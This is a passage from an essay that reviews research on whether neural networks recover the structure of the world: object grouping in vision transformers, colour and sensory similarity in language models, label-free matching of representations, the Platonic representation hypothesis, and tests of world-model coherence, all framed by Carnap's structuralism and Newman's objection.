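To test for grouping, Li and colleagues trained probes to tell whether two patches lie on the same object, using photographs in which people had outlined the objects. A linear probe did poorly because it scores each patch separately and so can't check whether the two agree. Their best probe computed xᵀWy + b, where x and y are the two patches' vectors and W is a table of learned weights. On DINOv2, a later version of DINO, it was 90.2 per cent accurate, compared with 72.6 per cent for always answering "different". It also did better than a probe that first sorted patches by kind of object, such as dog or chair, so the vectors contain information beyond the kind of object.

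They then used the probe to isolate the part of each vector that carries this information, shuffled these parts among the patches of each image, and retrained a system that outlines objects. Its score for outlining individual objects, which measures overlap with the true outlines, fell from 35.1 to 28.2 per cent, and its score for marking regions by kind fell from 44.1 to 39.2. Shuffling also raised DINO's own training error from 0.618 to 0.675, which suggests that grouping helps with the task the network was trained on. When they instead replaced each patch's part with the average for its true object, the score for individual objects rose to 37.0. However, the isolated parts may also contain information about a patch's appearance, so the loss of grouping may not explain the whole drop.

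Adeli, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like Object Grouping in Self-supervised Vision Transformers*, compared networks with 72 students. The students judged whether two dots on a photograph were on the same object, and were right 90 per cent of the time. A small network trained to do the task from the patch vectors of DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2, was right 91.9 per cent of the time. With vectors from transformers trained to name objects in labelled photographs, accuracy was only 70.6 to 72.2 per cent.

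Adeli and colleagues also measured grouping without training a probe. They compared the patch under the central dot with every other patch and checked how well high similarity identified patches of the same object. Networks that did better on this measure tended to have vectors that better predicted the students' reaction times (rank correlation 0.95 across nine networks). They then trained four of the weaker networks to copy DINOv3's table of similarities between patches, and accuracy on the dot task rose by about 8 to 18 percentage points. Much of the information about objects is therefore in the similarities, as Carnap's method would require.

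### Two identical cups

When two identical white cups stand side by side, each handle looks more like the other handle than like the body of its own cup. If patches count as similar when they look alike, quasi-analysis puts both handles in one group and both bodies in another, so neither group is a cup. This would not have been a problem for Carnap, who used similarity to recover qualities, not physical things. But a network that grouped patches only by appearance would find kinds of surface rather than individual objects.

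Real networks show a milder form of this problem. Singal (2026) found in *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon* that probes were 12 to 13 percentage points worse at separating two objects of the same kind than two objects of different kinds. Simple similarity between patch vectors accounted for about half of this gap. Li and colleagues tested DINOv2 on a picture of two identical red cars, a red car of another make and a red boat. The probe could tell the cars apart in the middle layers, but in later layers it increasingly treated all the red cars as one object. This group is spurious in much the same way as some of Carnap's, because any two of its members are alike but they don't belong to a single thing.

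Groups can also be missing. According to Singal, the probability that a probe links two patches of the same object falls with the distance d between them, roughly as

P = a·e^(−d/λ) + c,

where λ sets how quickly the link weakens and c is the level at which it stops falling. On large objects in DINOv3, the probability fell from 0.74 for patches less than three steps apart to 0.50 for patches more than 22 steps apart. The probes correctly linked 97.5 per cent of pairs on objects of two to four patches but only 61.6 per cent on objects of 64 or more. Singal connects the constant c with the kind of object, which would explain why distant patches remain partly linked and why two objects of the same kind are hard to separate.

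Suppose a train covers five patches in a row, numbered 1 to 5, and a network links only patches up to two steps apart. The largest groups of mutually linked patches are {1,2,3}, {2,3,4} and {3,4,5}, and none of them covers the whole train. Following the links from patch to patch, as Carnap did to separate the senses, would recover the whole train, but a single mistaken link to another train on the next track would merge the two trains.

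The right grouping can also depend on what we count as an object. Singal found that probes link a mug's handle to the mug as often as they link two patches within the mug. This is correct if the object is the whole mug, but not if the handle is a separate object. The people who outlined the objects made that choice before the probe was trained.

### What position adds

A model can tell the identical cups apart by position, which a vision transformer receives as part of its input. *Formalizing the Binding Problem* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines an object by its set of features and assumes that no two objects share exactly the same set, so location often has to be the feature that differs.

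They also measured how well DINOv2 records which features go together. A list of colours and shapes can't distinguish a red square and a blue circle from a blue square and a red circle. In pictures of 18 coloured shapes, the summary vector for the whole image contained 48.5 per cent of the information about which combinations were present, while the patch vectors together contained 92.2 per cent. The summary vector resembles one of Carnap's undivided experiences, and the patches resemble the starting point he preferred in 1961, a particular colour at a particular place.

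*Objects as Addresses* (Sabri, Bilodeau and colleagues, 2026) provides the strictest test of whether networks separate individuals. It compared pairs of patches on one animal with pairs on two animals of the same kind, such as two zebras. The pairs were matched for the distance and direction between patches, so neither the kind of animal nor closeness could give the answer. Each method was scored by how often it ranked a same-animal pair above a different-animal pair, so guessing would score 0.5. Across eight networks, similarity between patch vectors scored only 0.55 to 0.63, while the best measures based on attention scored 0.62 to 0.81.

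In some attention heads, patches on the same individual attend to a common region of the image, which Sabri and colleagues call their address. A person's head and torso look different but usually share an address. In DINOv2, addresses distinguished parts of one person from matching parts of two people with a score of 0.935, compared with 0.651 for the patch vectors. When Sabri and colleagues pasted identical copies of a zebra into a picture, each copy had its own address. Moving one copy moved its address and left the other's almost unchanged.

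To test the cause, they replaced the part of a patch's vector that directs its attention with the corresponding part from a patch on another person. The patch then attended to the other person. Later heads still favoured the original person, so the edit controlled one head rather than the network's whole assignment of patches to people. Still, the experiment shows how unlike parts can belong together by having the same relation to a place. This is closer to Carnap's second route to objects, through structure, than to his first.

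Outlines provide another clue to which patches belong to the same object. In *I Walk the Line*, Tartaglini and Lepori (2026) used pictures of two identical blobs placed close together, so that neither appearance nor distance was enough to tell them apart. A probe on DINOv2 was 98.7 per cent accurate at telling whether two patches were on the same blob. Rotating or rearranging the patches, which broke the outlines but kept each patch's contents, lowered accuracy to at most 87.2 per cent. The researchers also found attention heads that respond when an outline continues from one patch into the next. Disabling the five strongest of these heads often reduced accuracy more on intact blobs than on scrambled ones, although the researchers consider this result preliminary.

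These tests don't always rank training methods the same way. A masked autoencoder, which learns by filling in missing patches, had the weakest grouping in the study by Li and colleagues, at 76.3 per cent. But it beat the label-trained transformers on the dot task and scored highest on the blobs, at 99.0 per cent. So it seems to contain information about objects that some probes miss on natural photographs.

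### Motion and time

Parts of one object usually move together, whatever they look like. Lifting a cup would show whether it is glued to its saucer, which a photograph may not show. *Object Concepts Emerge from Motion* (2026) cites a 1983 study by Philip Kellman and Elizabeth Spelke, in which four-month-olds who had watched a rod move behind a block reacted as if its two visible ends were joined. They showed no sign of this when the rod had stayed still.

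Prediction over time also rewards a network for tracking hidden objects. When a hand passes in front of one of two identical cups, the network will predict later frames better if it keeps a record of the hidden cup's position. Similarity of appearance would not be enough to tell which cup has reappeared, because both look the same. *iSEE* (2026) applies self-supervised training, which uses no human labels, to this problem, known as object permanence. Carnap similarly relied on continuity to connect different views of one object.

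### Colours, pitches and tastes from text

Models trained only on text can learn how colours are related. Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021), in *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, tested this with BERT and two other early language models. The study used CIELAB, a colour space with coordinates for lightness, red to green, and blue to yellow. The distance between two colours in this space roughly matches how different they look to people.

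One study compared the similarities among 18 colour words in each model with the similarities among the colours in CIELAB. When the words appeared in matching sentences, BERT's best layer had a rank correlation of 0.24 with CIELAB, which means that it ranked two pairs of colours in the same order as CIELAB about 62 per cent of the time. Randomly shuffling the colours removed any significant correlation. But simple word vectors reached 0.23 and co-occurrence statistics up to 0.17, so BERT added little to what can be learned from word use.

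Abdou and colleagues also trained a linear map to predict the CIELAB coordinates of colour samples, and BERT scored 0.76 after they subtracted the score for shuffled colours. This apparently much stronger result is hard to interpret because they represented each sample by averaging the vectors of the names that 51 people had given it. A sample that half of them called blue and half green would lie midway between the vectors for those two words. Even random word vectors would preserve these proportions, so a linear map could recover much of the colour from people's choices of names. Shuffling the colours doesn't control for this, because it also breaks the connection between names and colours.

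Later models could rate similarities directly. In *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*, Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to rate the similarity of pairs of stimuli and compared the ratings with human data. These are the main correlations they report.

| Stimuli | Model | Correlation with people |
|---|---|---|
| Pitches | GPT-4 | 0.92 |
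| Loudness levels | GPT-3.5 | 0.89 |
| Colours | GPT-4 | 0.89 |
| Spoken consonants | GPT-4 | 0.57 |
| Tastes | GPT-3.5 | 0.54 |
| Timbres of instruments | GPT-3.5 | 0.42 |

Two halves of the human group agreed at 0.90 for pitches but only 0.46 for consonants, so noise in the human data partly explains the lower score for consonants. The models' ratings also had familiar patterns. Pitches formed a spiral, because the models rated notes an octave apart as especially similar, and colours formed a wheel.

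However, Marjieh and colleagues gave the models colours as codes such as #FF0000, which specify amounts of red, green and blue light. A model that knows this convention can calculate which colours are close. Similarly, GPT-4 explained its pitch ratings in terms of octaves and frequency ratios. Each prompt also included three human ratings as examples. The high correlations show that text contains enough information to predict the ratings, but a model could calculate the ratings when asked, without storing colours in an arrangement like ours.

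Two newer studies therefore examined the models' activations. *Geometry of Human Perceptual Domains Emerges Transiently in LLM Representations* (2026) found human-like arrangements of colours, emotions, pitches and tastes in only some layers. Pitches formed a smooth arc. Tastes matched human judgements less closely, and their arrangement appeared early but quickly became less clear. *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) found that different languages partly shared an arrangement of colours. Its match with perceptual colour space was weak, peaked in the middle layers and collapsed near the output. Yet the models classified colours with 96.7 per cent accuracy in the layers with the best match, so they can use colour categories well without reproducing the distances people perceive.

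### Does training on images help?

Marjieh and colleagues found that the correlation between GPT-4's similarity judgments and people's exceeded the average for two older GPT models by 0.15 for colours, 0.16 for pitches, 0.16 for tastes and 0.14 for consonants. Unlike the older models, GPT-4 was trained on images as well as text. If the images had taught it about colour, its advantage should have been largest for colour, but it was about the same for all four. They attribute the improvement to better training on text. This is only an indirect comparison, because GPT-4 differed from the older models in many other ways and received the colours as codes rather than images.

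In another task, models rate how strongly people experience a concept through each sense. Thunder, for example, is mainly heard. In *Exploring Multimodal Perception in Large Language Models Through Perceptual Strength Ratings* (2025), GPT-4 came closer to human ratings than GPT-4o, a later model designed to handle images and sound. Every model's ratings differed from people's more than people's ratings differed from each other. *Contextualized sensorimotor norms* reports similar difficulties with single words, but also that further training on some human ratings can substantially improve a model's performance. Training on more examples can therefore close at least part of the gap without adding new senses.

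Words may also affect how models trained on images represent colour. *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models* (2026) extracted vectors for 100 hues spaced evenly around a standard computer colour wheel. The vectors for hues that English speakers call green were bunched together, and the study concludes that language had distorted the models' representation of the wheel. But equal steps on this wheel don't look equal to people, who also see a wide stretch of it as much the same green. Comparing the vectors with CIELAB, a colour space designed to match the differences people see, would help separate the effect of words from ordinary colour vision.

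The evidence that language affects how models name colours is clearer. When Marjieh and colleagues had GPT-4 name the same colour codes in English and Russian, it used different categories in each language. Russian has separate everyday words for light blue and dark blue, and GPT-4 applied them to separate ranges of colours, roughly as Russian speakers do.

### More than relations?

People also learn about the senses from language. Ciaccio and Rinaldi (2025), in *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations*, note that we can acquire concepts from patterns of word use as well as from seeing and tasting. Marjieh and colleagues mention that people blind from birth can have a rich understanding of colour. Someone who has never seen orange can know that it is closer to red than to blue.

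*Symbols and grounding in large language models* argues that if models with and without a connection to the senses don't differ measurably, we have little reason to think the connection matters for the question we are studying. This is a fair standard, but the result depends on what we measure. Similarity ratings measure only relations among colours or sounds, so two systems could agree on every rating even if only one had sensations, or only one could pick out a red apple in a photograph. On the older reading of Carnap, such agreement would leave out the qualities themselves, but on Friedman's reading it would be enough for science.

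Text relates some sensory words to physical quantities as well as to each other, so a language model can learn some of these relations without receiving light or sound. A code such as #FF0000 connects the word "red" to measured amounts of light, and a frequency connects the name of a note to a physical vibration. Tastes and timbres have no equally simple codes, which may be one reason why the models predicted them less well. The similarity studies don't test whether a model learns anything about the sensations beyond such relations.

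## Can two representations be matched by structure alone?

Studies that compare a model's colours with people's usually start from the names, so the researchers already know which of the model's colours corresponds to which of ours. A harder test is to leave out the names and match two sets of points using only the distances within each set. This is an experimental version of Carnap's railway map without names.

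Four cities are enough to show how it works. The table gives rough distances in kilometres.

| | Paris | Berlin | Rome |
|---|---|---|---|
| London | 340 | 930 | 1,430 |
| Paris | | 880 | 1,110 |
| Berlin | | | 1,180 |

Suppose a second list gives the distances between four unnamed points that stand for the same cities. There are 24 ways to match the points with the names, but only one preserves the distances. The shortest distance must be between London and Paris, and the longest between London and Rome, so the point common to both pairs is London. The other point in the closest pair is Paris, the other point in the farthest pair is Rome, and the remaining point is Berlin.

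If the second list is inexact, one can score each matching by summing the squared differences between corresponding distances. With exact distances, the right matching scores 0. Swapping London and Paris scores about 210,000, and every other wrong matching scores more than 580,000. London and Paris are the easiest to confuse because they are close together and so have similar distances to the other cities.

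More accurate distances can't identify the correct matching if the layout is symmetric. When four cities lie at the corners of a rectangle that isn't a square, four of the 24 possible matchings fit the distances perfectly. For a square, eight do, as with Newman's ring.

### Colours without their names

Trying every matching soon becomes impossible. For 93 colours, the number of matchings has 145 digits. Kawakita, Oizumi and colleagues (2023), in *Gromov-Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences*, used a method that improves a matching gradually. It looks for the table of weights Γ that minimises

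Σ (Dᵢⱼ − D′ₖₗ)² Γᵢₖ Γⱼₗ,

where the sum runs over all i, j, k and l. Dᵢⱼ is the distance between items i and j in the first set, D′ₖₗ is the distance between items k and l in the second, and Γᵢₖ is the weight on matching i with k. This is the score from the city example, except that an item can be matched partly with one item and partly with another. The search can get stuck at a solution that small changes don't improve, so Kawakita and colleagues ran it 500 times and kept the solution with the lowest score. They used the colours' names only afterwards, to count how many matches were right.

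They applied the method to similarity ratings from 426 people with typical colour vision, 257 people with red-green colour blindness, and two GPT models that received the colours as codes. They also included distances in two standard colour spaces, because the models might have just calculated their ratings from those distances. The table compares each set of ratings or distances with the ratings from people with typical colour vision.

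| Compared with typical colour vision | Correlation when the names are known | Colours matched without names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.77 | 91.4% |
| CIELAB colour space | 0.71 | 4.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.62 | 11.8% |
| RGB colour space | 0.60 | 5.4% |
| People with colour blindness | 0.57 | 7.5% |

Random guessing would match about 1.1 per cent of the colours correctly. CIELAB correlates with human ratings almost as well as GPT-4 does, yet label-free matching paired only four of its 93 colours correctly. A high correlation means that the correct matching fits fairly well, but label-free matching works only if the correct matching also fits better than the alternatives. GPT-3.5's errors were mostly between similar colours.

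The result makes it unlikely that GPT-4 simply reports distances in one of these colour spaces. Like other results based on ratings, it doesn't show how GPT-4 stores colours. Kawakita and colleagues note that the participants came from an English-speaking region and that GPT-4 probably learned mostly from English, so a shared culture may have contributed to the match.

The same method can compare people with each other. Kawakita et al., in *Is My "red" Your "red"?*, report that it correctly matches the colour similarities of people with typical vision without using colour names, but can't match those of colour-blind people to those of people with typical vision. They conclude that one typical person's red is another's "from a structural perspective". IAI's *Recent claims we all see the same colors are mistaken* objects to the stronger conclusion in press coverage that people experience colours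 the same way. A match, like agreement on similarity ratings, does not show whether the sensations are the same.

Objects have been harder to match than colours. *Investigating Fine- and Coarse-grained Structural Correspondences* (2025) compared human judgments of object images with 27 vision networks. In the lowest-scoring solutions, some networks trained with labels or captions matched people well above chance, but no network trained on images alone did. The study concludes that linguistic information makes the finer match possible. The human judgments may depend partly on what the objects are called, which would favour networks that had learned from words.

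### Pictures and words

Brett Roads and Bradley Love proposed that a concept's similarities to all other concepts form a signature that recurs in different kinds of data. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (Ramidi and Scharp, 2026) describes how they derived one set of vectors from text and others based on which things occur together in images and sounds. They scored each possible matching between sets by how well the similarities agreed. The right matching became easier to recognise as they added concepts, because each signature then contained more similarities.

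Ramidi and Scharp also describe a 2023 study by Kaarina Aho, Roads and Love that applied this idea to how children learn words. A simulated learner was given some links between words and images and had to match two new words with two new images. It was right about 80 per cent of the time with 21 known concepts and about 90 per cent with 83, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. It did better when it acquired concepts in the order children do. The known links make this task easier than matching the cities, where nothing is named at the start.

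Schnaus and colleagues matched pictures with words without using any known links between them. With ten categories, there are about 3.6 million possible matchings, few enough to check them all, and the best combinations of models matched every category correctly. A classifier built on the same principle correctly labelled 51.1 per cent of the images in a standard ten-category test, compared with 10 per cent for guessing. But people can name thousands of things, and the number of wrong matchings grows much faster than the number of categories.

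Researchers had already used structure to translate words between languages. One method, by Mikel Artetxe and colleagues, sorts each word's similarities to the other words in its language, then pairs it with a word in the other language whose sorted list looks similar. Carnap's reader does something similar when counting the stops along each line from a junction. The first pairs are rough, but they are good enough to find a rotation of one language's vectors onto the other's. That rotation gives better pairs, which then give a better rotation. The method works even for English and Finnish.

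### Translating between text models

A text-embedding model turns a passage into a single vector, so that passages with similar meanings have vectors that lie close together. Vectors from different models can't be compared directly. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a translator, vec2vec, on a million vectors from each of two models. The two sets came from different passages, so no vector had a counterpart in the other set.

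The translator maps each model's vectors into a shared space and out again. Its training imposes four requirements:

- another network should not be able to tell translated vectors from genuine ones;
- a vector that enters the shared space and returns to its own model should come back unchanged;
- a vector that goes to the other model and back should also come back unchanged;
- the similarities between pairs of vectors should survive translation.

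Jha and colleagues tested it by translating the vectors of new passages and checking whether the nearest of 8,192 vectors from the second model belonged to the same passage. For models built on different base networks, it did in 82 to 100 per cent of cases. Gromov-Wasserstein matching, the method from the colour study, matched almost none of these vectors correctly, even though it had both models' vectors for the same passages. Models built on the same base network were a much easier test, because at least 99 per cent of their vectors already matched without translation.

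The method also fails in some cases. On medical records, which are very different from the Wikipedia-based training text, accuracy between different base networks fell to between 1 and 60 per cent. For translations to and from CLIP, a model trained on images as well as text, it ranged from 0 to 72 per cent. For one pair of models, accuracy was still 81 per cent when one side's training set was reduced to 50,000 vectors, but only 1 per cent at 10,000. Accuracy fell to zero without the requirement to preserve similarities, or without the requirement that translating a vector to the other model and back recover the original. Training was also unstable, so Jha and colleagues kept the best of several runs.

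When translation works, it can reveal information about the texts behind a database of vectors. For some pairs of models, Jha and colleagues recovered information about up to 80 per cent of a set of company emails from their vectors, without access to the model that had produced the vectors. They needed a second model that they could run on their own text, and they knew the emails were in English.

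### The Platonic representation hypothesis

Jha and colleagues present their result as evidence for a strong form of the hypothesis in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024). The original hypothesis is that networks trained on different data and for different purposes are converging on "a shared statistical model of reality". The name refers to Plato's story of prisoners in a cave who see only shadows on a wall. In the analogy, training data are the shadows, and networks increasingly recover the world that casts them.

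Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision networks and found that those that did well on more tasks represented images in more similar ways. They also compared vision networks with language models, using pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. For each picture, they measured the overlap between its nearest neighbours in the vision network and its caption's nearest neighbours in the language model. The overlap was greater for better language models, but the score reached only 0.16 out of a possible 1, so with ten neighbours, fewer than two would be shared on average. Huh and colleagues leave open whether this is weak agreement or strong agreement obscured by noise. The test also uses known pairs of pictures and captions, so a positive score doesn't show that one could find the pairs from structure alone.

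They suggest three reasons for convergence. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, larger networks are more likely to find the best one, and networks favour simple solutions. They also prove a result about an idealised world made of separate events, in which every method of observation gives each event its own distinct observation. Two observations then occur together exactly as often as the events behind them. Some training methods produce vectors whose products approximate, up to a constant,

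log [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))],

which measures how much more often a and b occur together than they would by chance. In the idealised world, this table of numbers is the same for pictures, words and the events themselves, so networks trained on any of them would end up with the same similarities.

Real observations do not correspond one-to-one with events. The caption "a dog on a beach" fits many photographs, and Huh and colleagues admit that it is hard to see how a picture could convey "I believe in the freedom of speech". More detailed captions matched the pictures better, as expected if missing information limits the match.

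### What converges?

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) argue in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that network size distorts many of these comparisons. Measures that use all pairs of items give a positive score even to unrelated sets of vectors, and this score grows with the number of dimensions in the vectors relative to the number of items. Researchers also often compare every layer of one network with every layer of another and report the best score. Two networks with 12 layers each allow 144 comparisons, while two with 48 layers each allow 2,304, so deeper networks are more likely to get a high score by chance.

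Gröger and colleagues corrected for both problems by repeatedly shuffling which items correspond, then choosing the best layers and calculating the score again for each shuffle. They counted a score as agreement only if it was higher than shuffling usually produces. After this correction, measures of the whole arrangement largely stopped showing that agreement grows with network size. Representations of pictures and captions still matched in which items are neighbours, but not in how far apart those neighbours are. They call this weaker form of convergence Aristotelian, after Plato's student.

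Later work disputes the claim that convergence is limited to neighbours. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) reports that convergence extends to how the whole set of items is connected, but is weaker in tests that require closer agreement about distances. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, show that correcting for the choice of the best layers can remove the signs of global convergence, so the absence of those signs after correction doesn't settle whether networks converge globally. The studies agree most on the least demanding kind of convergence, in which networks place the same items near each other. This may not be enough for methods that depend on distances, like the one in the colour study.

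*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) gives a reason to distrust high similarity scores. It compared language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and found that untrained models were more alike than trained ones, with an average similarity of 0.864 against 0.612. The trained models were also most alike on hard problems, where their reasoning failed. The study attributes the remaining similarity to shared design and shared data. Shared design can make networks similar before they have learned anything, but it less obviously explains agreement between a vision network and a language model, which receive quite different inputs.

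*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) nevertheless calls the evidence for convergence "overwhelming", though it notes that researchers don't agree on what the representations converge to.

### From convergence to realism

Huh and colleagues connect their hypothesis with convergent realism, the view that science is getting closer to the truth. The argument for a structural version of this view has three steps. First, networks that differ in design, data and training arrive at similar structures. Second, the best explanation for this similarity is what the networks have in common, which is the world that produced their data. Third, the shared structure is therefore the structure of the world.

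Culcu (2025), in *Bridging Philosophy and Machine Learning*, points out that if networks discover real patterns, we should expect networks with different designs to converge. But convergence doesn't show that they have discovered real patterns, because they could converge for other reasons. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, argue that the evidence fits a more modest conclusion just as well, that learning from a lot of data leads models to organise information in similar, useful ways.

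Ramidi and Scharp accept that different kinds of data share a structure but reject the Platonic conclusion. They separate five claims that Huh and colleagues tend to combine: that a shared structure exists, that it is growing, that it is accurate, that it is becoming more accurate, and that it represents the fundamental structure of reality. Only the fifth claim is Platonic in their sense, and the evidence for the first doesn't establish the fifth.

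Their best example is the word "dragon". Its vector lies near those of "serpent" and "monster" in English, and the Portuguese word's vector lies near those of "serpente" and "monstro". Pictures of dragons have a similar place among other pictures. The structures match even though dragons don't exist, so the explanation must be that people who tell stories and draw pictures share ideas about dragons. The same explanation could apply to dogs. A defender of Huh and colleagues could answer that stories and pictures are part of reality too, so a statistical model of reality should include them. But finding a structure shared by everything people write and draw would then be much less interesting than finding the structure of the world that science describes.

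One rival explanation is that the networks learn from shared human data. People wrote the texts and chose what to photograph, and cameras record the wavelengths that human eyes can see. Another is that the networks are trained in similar ways. Many training methods pull related items together and spread the rest out over a sphere, which could make separately trained networks easier to match. Ramidi and Scharp add that all the data come from one planet, so even a structure shared by every creature on Earth might not be shared elsewhere.

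These explanations still involve the world. In Ramidi and Scharp's own account, things occur together in the world as people experience it, people produce texts and images with corresponding patterns, and networks learn those patterns. This gives good reason to think that when a network places mountains near trails, the placement has something to do with mountains and trails, but no reason to think that whatever the networks share is accurate.

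Agreement between sources is stronger evidence when the sources are more independent. In *Against All Likelihood*, Lopez-Paz (2026) defends a view close to structural realism, on which objective facts are those that stay the same when the perspective changes. But Lopez-Paz warns that asking one model the same question in different contexts can't expose errors shared by its entire training corpus. If the corpus repeated often enough that Berlin is the capital of France, the model might give that wrong answer in every context. Separate models trained on largely the same text can also share such errors.

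Ramidi and Scharp suggest building simulated worlds with known structure, producing pictures, sounds and descriptions from them, and checking whether separately trained networks recover that structure. One could then vary how much the sources have in common. Another test would be to compare networks with the brains of other species, since people did not produce those brains. However, those brains would all still come from Earth.

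### A link between representations

The label-free experiments escape Newman's objection because the relation they concern was given by similarity ratings that existed before anyone looked for a match. The best matching found was not guaranteed to pair 85 of 93 colours correctly, and for the colour spaces it didn't. We therefore learn far more from such a success than how many colours there are.

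Matching by structure establishes a relation between two representations, but not between either representation and the things it represents. The idealised proof by Huh and colleagues shows why. The proof works because replacing every event with its own picture or word leaves the table of co-occurrences unchanged. A reader therefore couldn't tell from the table whether its entries stand for events, pictures or words.

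Matching two representations can help us interpret one if we can already interpret the other. Jha and colleagues could read the emails because they could run the second model on English text and see which vectors went with which words. If they had matched two databases from unknown models, both in a language nobody could read, they would have learned that the databases had the same pattern, but not what any entry was about.

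## Can a model predict well with the wrong structure?

By Newman's argument, a claim that some relation has a certain pattern can hardly be false, but a claim about which sequences of moves a model allows easily can be, because the streets of a city or the rules of a game fix the legal sequences in advance. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) used such sequences to test whether a model has recovered the structure behind its training data.

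They considered worlds with a finite number of states and fixed rules for moving between them. Their compression test checks whether a model allows the same continuations after two histories that lead to the same state, and their distinction test checks whether it allows different ones after histories that lead to different states.

### A town with twelve intersections

Suppose a town has twelve intersections, in four columns numbered from west to east and three rows numbered from south to north. Two-way streets join neighbouring intersections. A taxi starts in the south-west corner and moves north, east, south or west (N, E, S or W). A move is illegal if there is no street in that direction.

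| Moves so far | Intersection reached | Is E, E legal next? | Is W, W legal next? |
|---|---|---|---|
| E, N | Column 2, row 2 | Yes | No |
| N, E | Column 2, row 2 | Yes | No |
| E, E, N | Column 3, row 2 | No | Yes |

Suppose a model allows the moves E, E after E, N but not after N, E. It fails the compression test because both histories take the taxi to the same intersection. A model that allows E, E after all three histories fails the distinction test because it treats columns 2 and 3 alike.

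Checking only the next move would miss the confusion between columns, because all four moves are legal at both intersections and a model that mixes them up can still predict a legal move. Vafa and colleagues give an extreme example, a version of Connect 4 in which players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a program that always gives every column the same probability predicts a legal move in more than 99 per cent of positions.

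If a model passed both tests for every history, we could group the histories by the continuations it allows. The groups would match the intersections one to one, and moves would connect the groups as streets connect the intersections. This is an isomorphism in Newman's sense. Researchers can test for it without a probe, so they can't choose a convenient map from activations to the world.

### The streets of Manhattan

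Vafa and colleagues applied the tests to transformers trained on taxi routes through Manhattan, which they represented as 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each model received a start, a destination and the turns so far, and learned to predict the next turn. One model learned from shortest routes, another from shortest routes after random changes to street lengths, and a third from random walks.

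The table gives the results in per cent. Compression is measured on pairs of histories with the same position and destination, and is the share of those pairs that the model treated alike. For pairs that differ in position or destination, recall is the share of the real differences in continuations that the model reproduced, and precision is the share of the model's distinctions that were real.

| Training routes | Legal next turns | Intersection read by a probe | Compression | Distinction: precision | Distinction: recall |
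|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | About 100 | 91 | 10 | 35 | 20 |
| Shortest, with altered lengths | About 100 | 92 | 5 | 37 | 24 |
| Random walks | About 100 | 99 | 50 | 99 | 100 |

When the model trained on shortest routes was given new pairs of places, 97 per cent of its routes between them were the shortest possible. But it usually treated two histories differently even when they led to the same place.

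Vafa and colleagues then drew the map implied by the random-walk model's routes. They kept the real intersections and added a false street only when a route required one. The resulting map had streets labelled north-west that ran east, and others that would have needed flyovers. As a control, they added random errors to legal routes at the model's error rate, which produced a map much closer to the real one. But the control altered isolated turns, whereas a model may take several wrong turns in a row once its estimate of its position is wrong, so the comparison doesn't show that the model's own map is wrong.

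Detours made the models less reliable. When Vafa and colleagues replaced about 1 per cent of the turns with random legal ones, the shortest-route model's share of valid routes fell from 99 to 69 per cent. When they replaced half, none were valid. The random-walk model still produced valid routes 97 per cent of the time with half the turns replaced, and 74 per cent with three-quarters replaced. This may be partly because it scored better on compression and distinction, but it had also trained on about 30 times as many routes, many of them indirect.

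The results for Othello were similar. The network trained on random games did well on both tests and kept making legal moves after forced detours. The one trained on championship games did poorly on both and failed as soon as it faced a detour.

Language models can also solve puzzles without passing these tests. Vafa and colleagues gave several models clues about how three people were seated. GPT-4 solved every puzzle in which the clues determined the whole arrangement. But when two sets of clues left the same arrangements possible, GPT-4 accepted the same further clues for both only 21 per cent of the time.

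### An accurate map and a lost taxi

*World Modeling in Transformers* re-examined the random-walk model by studying its internals and reached a different conclusion. The paper's probe for coordinates, described earlier, did not settle whether the network uses the city's layout, but there is much stronger evidence that the network uses its record of the current intersection.

The researchers found a direction in the activations for each intersection. They subtracted the direction for the taxi's current intersection and added the direction for another. Both intersections were one move from the destination, but the moves were different. The network chose the right move for the new intersection in 93 per cent of 200 tests. It never did so without the edit, and did so in only 8 per cent of tests when the researchers used the directions of random intersections. The network also contained information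 about streets. When the researchers inserted an intersection's direction and supplied a turn, the direction of the correct next intersection grew most for 76.6 per cent of streets.

The network fails because it sometimes confuses one intersection with another. It represents more than 4,500 intersections mostly in 244 dimensions, so the directions that represent them overlap. If the signal for the current intersection weakens, the signal for another can exceed it, and the network may then choose a turn that is legal only at that other intersection. This happens most often when a route is already long but the destination is still far away. Such positions made up 0.1 per cent of positions in ordinary routes but 5.4 per cent in the test that produced the strange map. Many of these errors are harmless, because intersections with the same legal turns tend to be represented by similar directions.

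The researchers also examined 146 pairs of histories from the compression test. The network failed on 94 of them, but in every pair its activations correctly indicated the shared intersection. When the researchers lengthened the continuations by moving the destinations further away, the compression score fell from 0.98 to 0.17, although the histories stayed the same. The score therefore depends partly on how hard the continuations are.

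It is also a strict score. The test tries 30 continuations for each pair, and a single wrongly rejected one is enough for the pair to fail. If each continuation had an independent 2.3 per cent chance of rejection, the share of pairs that passed would be

0.977³⁰ ≈ 0.50.

A compression score of 50 per cent is thus compatible with a model that handles almost 98 per cent of the continuations correctly.

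A model can do well on a probe and still fail a coherence test. The probe shows that an activation contains the taxi's position at one moment, and the edits show that the network uses it. To pass the coherence test, the network must also keep track of that position through every later move and choose its turns accordingly. A network that fails may still have a map, but we can't rely on its routes to be consistent with a single map.

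The network's failures may not all come from losing its place, because compression rose only from 0.52 to 0.69 when the researchers kept adding the direction of the correct intersection during the test. They also found that the models trained on shortest routes do have poor maps. Only 13 to 17 per cent of intersections could be identified at least 90 per cent of the time, compared with 99.6 per cent in the random-walk model. The earlier probe scores of 91 and 92 per cent were averages over many positions, which can hide failures at rarely visited intersections.

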